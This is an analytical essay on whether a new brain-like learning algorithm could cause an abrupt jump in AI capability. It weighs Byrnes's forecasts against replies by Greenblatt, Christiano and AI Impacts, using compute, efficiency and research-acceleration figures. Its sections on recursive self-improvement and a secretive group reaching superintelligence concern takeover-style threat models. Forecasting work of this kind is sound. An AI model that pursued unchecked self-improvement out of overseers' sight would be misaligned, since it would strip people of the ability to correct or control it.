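Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable untapped source of progress. They already use most of their computation to train large models, instead of training billions of small ones and deleting what each one learned. He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems improve AI research or collect their own training data, but human evolution isn't evidence for either.

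Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught them signs, but none of the animals has mastered a human language. Something about the human brain makes culture possible, so a fairly small biological change did have very large effects, but they took a long time to accumulate.

A new learning algorithm might not have to wait for culture to accumulate as humans did, because it could start with a digital copy of much of what humanity has written. The slow growth of human culture therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm's progress would be slow. But existing language models already learn from the same text, so access to it would give the new algorithm a lead only if it could learn much more from that text than they do.

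### Whether partial versions would be useful

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that each helped when they first appeared, because natural selection searches only near what already exists. In the commenter's example, there are 20 innovations, and engineers who had found only some of them might be able to build an AI that matched unskilled workers or was extremely expensive to run. Finding the rest could take a long time. The commenter adds that one innovation might still account for most of the value.

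Another commenter answers that people who copy a finished brain might skip the earlier versions that were useful to our ancestors. The commenter compares this to copying a steam engine. Inventors developed the engine step by step from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes answers that partial versions could exist without being impressive. A brain that helped an early mammal find food has no obvious commercial use, and a new kind of AI will get little attention until it can do something that language models can't. He expects it to reach that point only when it is nearly finished.

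The steam-engine reply works best if engineers have a finished design to copy. By Byrnes's own account, they don't, because neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Researchers are more likely to work out one principle at a time and try each in existing systems. In 1980, for example, Kunihiko Fukushima based an early image-recognition network on Hubel and Wiesel's findings about the visual cortex. Convolutional networks grew out of that work and were useful without copying the rest of the brain.

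Byrnes doubts that this will happen again with the most important part. He thinks AI researchers already know about the brain's other useful methods, such as learning from errors in predicted reward, and that the missing ingredient is the cortical algorithm. If that algorithm is a single idea, discovering part of it may not be useful. The evidence for cortical uniformity is compatible with a single idea, but also with an algorithm made of several parts that repeats across the cortex.

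### What a single example can establish

The brain proves that a learner with human abilities is physically possible and sets an upper limit on the energy and data such a learner needs. A brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. By age 20, a person has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words. Large language models train on trillions, around 10,000 times as many.

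The limit on data counts only words, but people also learn by seeing, touching and acting, and evolution supplied inductive biases that took hundreds of millions of years to develop. To match human learning from the same number of words, an engineer might have to discover those biases as well as the learning rule. The limit on energy applies to running a finished design on biological hardware and doesn't include the energy needed to find that design.

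Even so, the gap in data is good evidence that better learners than today's are possible, though it doesn't show whether they require a fundamentally different algorithm. One of Byrnes's critics quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, today's models might lack only better biases, or additional parts like those that surround the cortex, and developers could add them one by one.

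The brain's existence is also weak evidence about how quickly engineers will succeed. People knew from birds for thousands of years that flight was possible, but nobody could have used birds to predict that the first powered aeroplane would fly in 1903. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show that it is easy to find, because even if it evolves on only one planet in a billion, anyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it did. Byrnes expects the final steps to need very little computing power or research, but his forecast depends on his theory of how the brain works. The brain would be equally good proof of possibility if those steps took a century.

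## Whether one discovery could cause an abrupt jump

A new learning algorithm would cause an abrupt jump only if its first useful version were far better than the systems already in use. People argued about how likely that is long before large language models existed.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Byrnes

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that intelligence may depend on a few deep insights, and that a small team that found them could build an AI able to improve its own program. Each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next, so it might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. Hanson thought that intelligence comes mostly from a huge number of small innovations and a large stock of knowledge. Because teams copy and buy each other's improvements, he expected no single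 project to get far ahead of the rest.

Since then, general learning methods have replaced many hand-built systems, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Hanson's. But the leading models are built by large companies, several of which are at similar levels, and depend on vast amounts of human writing, much as Hanson would have expected. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, Christiano treats Yudkowsky's old belief that a small group would develop advanced AI first as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement.

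Byrnes still holds that belief, though his version doesn't need an AI that improves itself. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, meaning able to work things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects someone to develop a different, brain-like kind of AI, probably within 5 to 25 years. He thinks getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. In AI 2027, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step to take about two years at most, and possibly no time at all, because a single training run might pass both points.

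He also expects the new AI to need very little computation. He guesses that a human-level system could run on something like one gaming graphics card and train from scratch with a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, his example, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could finish that in a little over three weeks.

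Byrnes's main reason is the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that he infers from the brain. He also argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but offers no clear way past what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in board games. Reaching the level of a skilled human would take most of the work, and going further would take little more. Developers could then add neurons, run the system faster or make copies that share what they learn.

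Byrnes challenges sceptics to say what would slow this down. If adding hardware is easy, the bottleneck must be something else. It would have to allow impressive work but prevent superintelligence throughout hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of anything that fits. If researchers got stuck, he expects they would find the missing tricks in the 100,000 or so existing papers on how the brain works.

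### The replies

AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused a jump. Simplicity alone is therefore weak evidence that a discovery would cause one. Someone who expects a jump has to show that intelligence is unusually simple even for an invention, or that simple inventions cause jumps more often than they appear to have in the past.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. He lists a few ideas that could arguably have come much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and nuclear chain reactions. But nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on better suitcases, so that example is weak evidence about AI. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. It carried a $1 million prize and was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, but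 he points out that the proof might turn out to be simple.

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 167 years after it was proposed. The delay supports Byrnes's point that a valuable and well-known problem can stay unsolved for a very long time. But AI's role in the proof counts against his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine, and probably would not discover the next kind of AI. If AI can help to find a proof that generations of mathematicians missed, it may also help to find a better learning algorithm. The new algorithm would then arrive when AI was already doing much of the research, and it would have stronger systems to beat.

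Christiano's main objection is that weaker versions come first. Developers could use speed, scale and copying to make up for an early system's faults, so these advantages might be used up before AI reaches human level. On this view, the economy should show clear signs well in advance. One such forecast is that world output will double over a four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year.

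Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a detailed version of this objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that researchers would have an inefficient form of the new algorithm before a good one, and could combine that early form with language models. He expects someone to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also doubts that a simple idea is quick to perfect, because modern language models took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

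Greenblatt argues that computation could be a bottleneck, because early versions might need 1,000 times as much of it as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, closing that gap would take three years. Closing it within Byrnes's two years would require an improvement of about 32-fold a year.

Byrnes still thinks that early versions would be too unimpressive to matter, and that mixing in imitation would hold the new system back, just as Alice would learn less if she automatically repeated whatever Bob said in a given situation instead of asking what he meant. Greenblatt answers that the new system doesn't have to learn from human data that way. For example, language models get better at many unrelated tasks by training on computer code, and a brain-like system might benefit too.

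Byrnes then compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and his new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison supports the opposing view. If it holds, language models will automate a large share of human work first, and the new system will then overtake people over a year or two using vast computing resources. That would still be fast, but it wouldn't be an unexpected breakthrough from a small project.

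### Byrnes's 2026 update

After that exchange, Byrnes looked into how language models had improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes two schools of thought. One holds that once researchers have the right idea, they quickly approach the best results that the available data and hardware allow. The other holds that thousands of person-years of small improvements add up to gains of many orders of magnitude. Byrnes favours the first, which is consistent with an abrupt jump.

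He estimates that since 2018, changes to the core learning algorithm other than the transformer itself have saved less than a factor of ten in training computation, or about 30% a year. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training cost about $43,000 for GPT-2 and $73 for nanochat, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes's rough breakdown is:

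- 8-fold from better data
- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from running the calculations more efficiently

If he is right, small algorithmic improvements matter less than many people think, though he calls this only weak evidence about a future kind of AI. Data and hardware, which took years to improve, would then have a large role. Byrnes answers that a brain-like learner would need little of either, so researchers could test ideas much faster. He and Greenblatt disagree about this, among other things, and the history of language models can't settle it.

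### Why universality alone implies no jump

None of these arguments requires the new learner to be universal. A jump depends on how far one system is ahead of the others when it appears, and a universal guarantee only describes the range of problems on which a learner eventually succeeds. Suppose a new algorithm can learn everything people can, but needs ten times as much data and computation as existing methods on every task both can learn. It would be more general than anything before it, but for most purposes nobody would switch to it. Levin search is an extreme example of a general method that needs too much computation to be practical.

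A general AI could also be weak when it first arrives. AI Impacts notes that if an ideal AI would be much smarter than a person, then people are general intelligences that fall far short of the ideal. Narrow inventions can also cause jumps, as nuclear weapons did in explosive power.

A system good at AI research and little else could soon improve itself, just as a learner good at everything could. The argument that discovering a universal learner would cause a jump therefore has to rest on how efficient the first version is and how quickly people can use it.

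### Turning gains into years

If efficiency has been growing by a factor of *g* each year, a discovery that multiplies it by *F* is equivalent to log *F* / log *g* years of progress.

Suppose algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a rate between two existing estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* derives a figure of 2.23 from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and the eight-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues implies 2.8. At 2.5 times a year, a discovery that made algorithms 1,000 times as efficient would be worth about 7.5 years of algorithmic progress. A ten-year jump would take a gain of about 9,500-fold.

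But AI also improves because developers use more computation. If the amount they use grows fourfold a year, the combined improvement is tenfold a year. The same 1,000-fold discovery then equals only 3 years of progress, and a ten-year jump requires a 10¹⁰-fold gain.

Current rates may be higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For software progress, including better data, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

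The table uses Epoch AI's range and the earlier figure of 2.5, and assumes fivefold growth in computation.

| Yearly gain from software | Worth of a 1,000-fold discovery, software only | Worth with growing computation | Gain needed for a ten-year jump, software only | Gain needed with growing computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 years | 3.0 years | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 2.5 | 7.5 years | 2.7 years | 9,500 | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
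| 10 | 3.0 years | 1.8 years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁷ |
| 50 | 1.8 years | 1.3 years | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁴ |

The figures that include growing computation are better for judging a jump in what AI can do, because they track the overall progress of the best systems. They may slightly overstate the normal rate, since some measured software progress comes from using old discoveries at larger scale. But if the whole field sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, the same discovery would equal only about half as many years of progress.

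The transformer shows how hard these numbers are to reach. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the transformer's gain over older networks was about 91-fold, when extrapolated to the amount of computation in use when it appeared in 2017. At a combined rate of tenfold a year, that equals about two years of progress.

Byrnes's forecast can be converted into years of progress in the same way. The largest training run in an Epoch AI summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 25,000 times as many as Byrnes thinks a human-level system would need. If Grok 4 had fallen just short of human level, a 25,000-fold gain in efficiency would equal 11 years of software progress at 2.5-fold a year, or 4 years of combined progress if computation also grew fivefold a year. If software improved tenfold a year, the figures would be 4.4 and 2.6 years.

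The gain would equal ten years of progress, at the slower software rate and with computation growing, only if existing methods needed about 2 × 10³³ operations to reach human level, roughly 4 million times as many as Grok 4 used. Byrnes thinks they wouldn't reach it with any amount of computation. If he's right, the ratio has no finite value, and one would have to measure the jump on something both kinds of system can do, such as the length of the tasks they complete.

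These calculations also assume that someone uses the new algorithm at full scale. If it were trained on only ten chips and slightly beat the best existing system, the record would barely change at first.

### No useful partial version

A jump is most likely if the new algorithm is nearly useless until its last part is in place. Byrnes's argument about imitation supports this, because a system that learns from scratch may go through a long stage in which it can't compete with one that copies experts.

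AI Impacts considers whether a technology can "start high" in this way. For instance, the first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a tiny one first. But people don't care much about wingspan for its own sake. A new ability that could transform the economy would improve some broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit, and other technologies would already have made progress on that measure.

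AI can improve very fast without a discontinuity. Suppose existing systems improve 12.5-fold a year, while a new kind starts out worse but improves 100-fold a year. When the new kind catches up, the best available performance starts improving faster but doesn't jump. A year later, the new systems are 8 times as effective as the old ones, a lead of about ten months at the old rate. Under Byrnes's forecast, performance would jump only if researchers made most of the progress in one or two steps.

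Games give mixed evidence about how quickly AI would pass through the human range. Programs took many years to go from beginner to champion in chess and Go. But Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero would have needed only about 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled amateur to well beyond the best human. If growth in available computation and better software together gave a 12.5-fold improvement each year, that increase would take 16 months to a little over two years. A developer who started on ten chips could get 300 times as much computation immediately by moving to a data centre.

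### A compute overhang

A compute overhang, meaning hardware already in place that a new algorithm could use at once, is the easiest of the conditions to confirm. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s are enough to train a human-level system, this data centre could train 150,000 of them at once, or give a single system 150,000 times the computation it needs. A small company might be able to rent some of this hardware too, because according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, leading AI developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power.

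However, researchers can also use the same hardware to run bad early versions. A cluster that can perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations could train a learner 25,000 times less efficient than the one Byrnes describes. If such a learner would be useful, someone should be able to build it well before the efficient one. An overhang can therefore make the first version earlier and weaker, as Greenblatt argues about large clusters. It leads to a jump only if the discovery takes the algorithm from not working at any feasible scale to working with very little compute.

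Existing AI also limits the effect. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player. Millions of people can install it on the day it comes out, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Easy copying can make a jump larger only if the new software is already much better than what it replaces.

If the new algorithm needs more hardware than anyone has, progress will be much slower. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold increase takes about five years. A very large data centre takes about two years to build. Counting operations may also be misleading. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that current chips are bad at the long-distance communication between cells that a brain relies on.

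### A scale-dependent improvement found late

An algorithm whose advantage grows with computation could cause a bigger jump if researchers found it later. Forethought imagines an improvement that would give a 3-fold gain if found today but a 100-fold gain if found some years later, when training runs were larger.

Suppose the algorithm's advantage grew with computation as quickly as the transformer's did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Computation would have to rise about 40,000-fold for that advantage to grow from 3-fold to 100-fold, which would take more than six and a half years at fivefold growth a year. A discovery that late would be worth about 5 years of software progress at 2.5-fold a year, but less than 2 years of progress from software and growing computation combined. So even a long delay might produce only a moderate jump in what the best systems can do.

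Improvements of this kind are probably common. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts networks that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with scale. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant 2-fold gain. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth as many chip-hours as Meta used for a large Llama model, and on less powerful chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale. Reasoning training also seems to work badly or not at all on very small models.

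But a growing advantage also makes an algorithm harder to miss. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a terrible first attempt might have been 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would have noticed even with less careful experiments and worse judgement about which ideas to pursue. A long delay is most plausible for an idea that fails completely below some scale, or one that nobody tests at large scale because it looks poor in small tests.

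### Skill in many domains at once

A learner that became good at thousands of jobs in the same month would have a much larger effect than one that mastered them one by one. Byrnes expects the first kind because the same human brain design works for every trade. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without needing a different brain design. Byrnes thinks future AI will likewise need no separate research project for robotics or industrial design.

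The new system still wouldn't know everything on its first day. In Byrnes's account, it might know nothing about cryptocurrency, but could learn in a day what would take a person months or years. Such fast learning works best where reading and calculation are enough. Reading can't replace a three-year clinical trial, and in biology much of the necessary information may not exist yet.

AI Impacts examines a related argument, that a machine can replace a person only once it is good enough at every part of a job, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe in all conditions, they might be much better than drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when the cars become common. But people can usually combine their own strengths with a machine's long before the machine can do the whole job. Drivers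 used computers for navigation long before computers could drive, so navigation improved first.

Economic incentives can also soften the effect of a threshold. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the first fast guns would be so expensive that value for money would barely change. Similarly, if one missing skill kept AI out of thousands of jobs, developers would have a strong reason to pay for expensive, partial workarounds.

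Human ability isn't a single threshold either, because people differ a great deal and a machine may surpass them in translation years before it does in plumbing. Current models already have a wide range of skills, so a new learner would cause a jump in breadth only if its range quickly became much wider than theirs.

### Secrecy

A company that hides its progress can surprise everyone else without making a discontinuous advance. Suppose it works in secret for 18 months and improves twice as fast as the public trend. When it releases its system, outsiders see three years' worth of progress at once, which is 18 months more than they expected.

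This already happens on a small scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one step up and no change in the rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI.) The unreleased models show a faster rate. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment also suggest that the company thinks some of its methods are worth hiding.

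Byrnes expects the new kind of AI he predicts to become superintelligent before anyone offers it as a product, because its developers wouldn't need revenue to pay for computation and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system than selling it. If secrecy kept one group far ahead, that group could slow progress by choosing to use its lead for testing, which Byrnes thinks might add months but not years.

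Secrets in AI have often not lasted long. DeepSeek came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1 within months, while using less computation. Epoch AI suggests that rapid software progress helps explain this, especially if DeepSeek trained partly on the output of other models. Byrnes says that the researchers now working towards his new kind of AI publish their papers and code. If they continue, many groups will have the early pieces, and it will be hard for one to get far ahead unnoticed. But publication gives little warning if the last piece is decisive and takes only weeks to use.

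### AI that speeds up its own research

If AI does more of the research, even an ordinary series of improvements can speed up sharply. But AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs evidence beyond the fact that it exists.

There is now some direct evidence. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Cotra calculates what that would require if AI were the cause:

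1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If only the algorithms are improving faster, their rate has to rise by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation for experiments is held to its old growth, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
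3. Researchers then use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need still more labour to keep up the faster pace. Cotra's rough total is a factor of 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This agreement is interesting, but self-reports are unreliable. Much of the acceleration may also come from extra research computation, as Tadepalli argued. The size of the effect still surprised people who expect gradual progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

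Such a loop speeds up or fades depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Epoch AI describes a standard model in which doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. Suppose the amount of research that AI can do is proportional to that efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If *r* is 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the next two doublings take 8.5 and 6 months, and in theory infinitely many would fit into about three and a half years. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Existing estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

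The model probably leaves out an important limit, training computation. Forethought calculates that if computation had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that slower progress would have come from the transformer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat algorithmic progress as a result of investment in computation. Their model rules out a runaway loop in software alone by assumption, so it isn't independent evidence that such a loop is impossible.

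Faster research could also make a sudden discovery more likely to matter. If AI doubled the speed of progress, Greenblatt's 1,000-fold gap between a first inefficient version and a brain-like one would close in 18 months instead of three years. Byrnes considers this a minor effect, because he thinks an AI that good at research would already have the ability that matters. He expects fast progress because the remaining problems will be easy, while most other people who expect a rapid rise think the problems will be hard and that AI will put far more effort into solving them.

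Epoch AI's essay argues that limits on computation would probably prevent a runaway acceleration. It still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. At the essay's estimate of the current rate, a gain that large would take five years.
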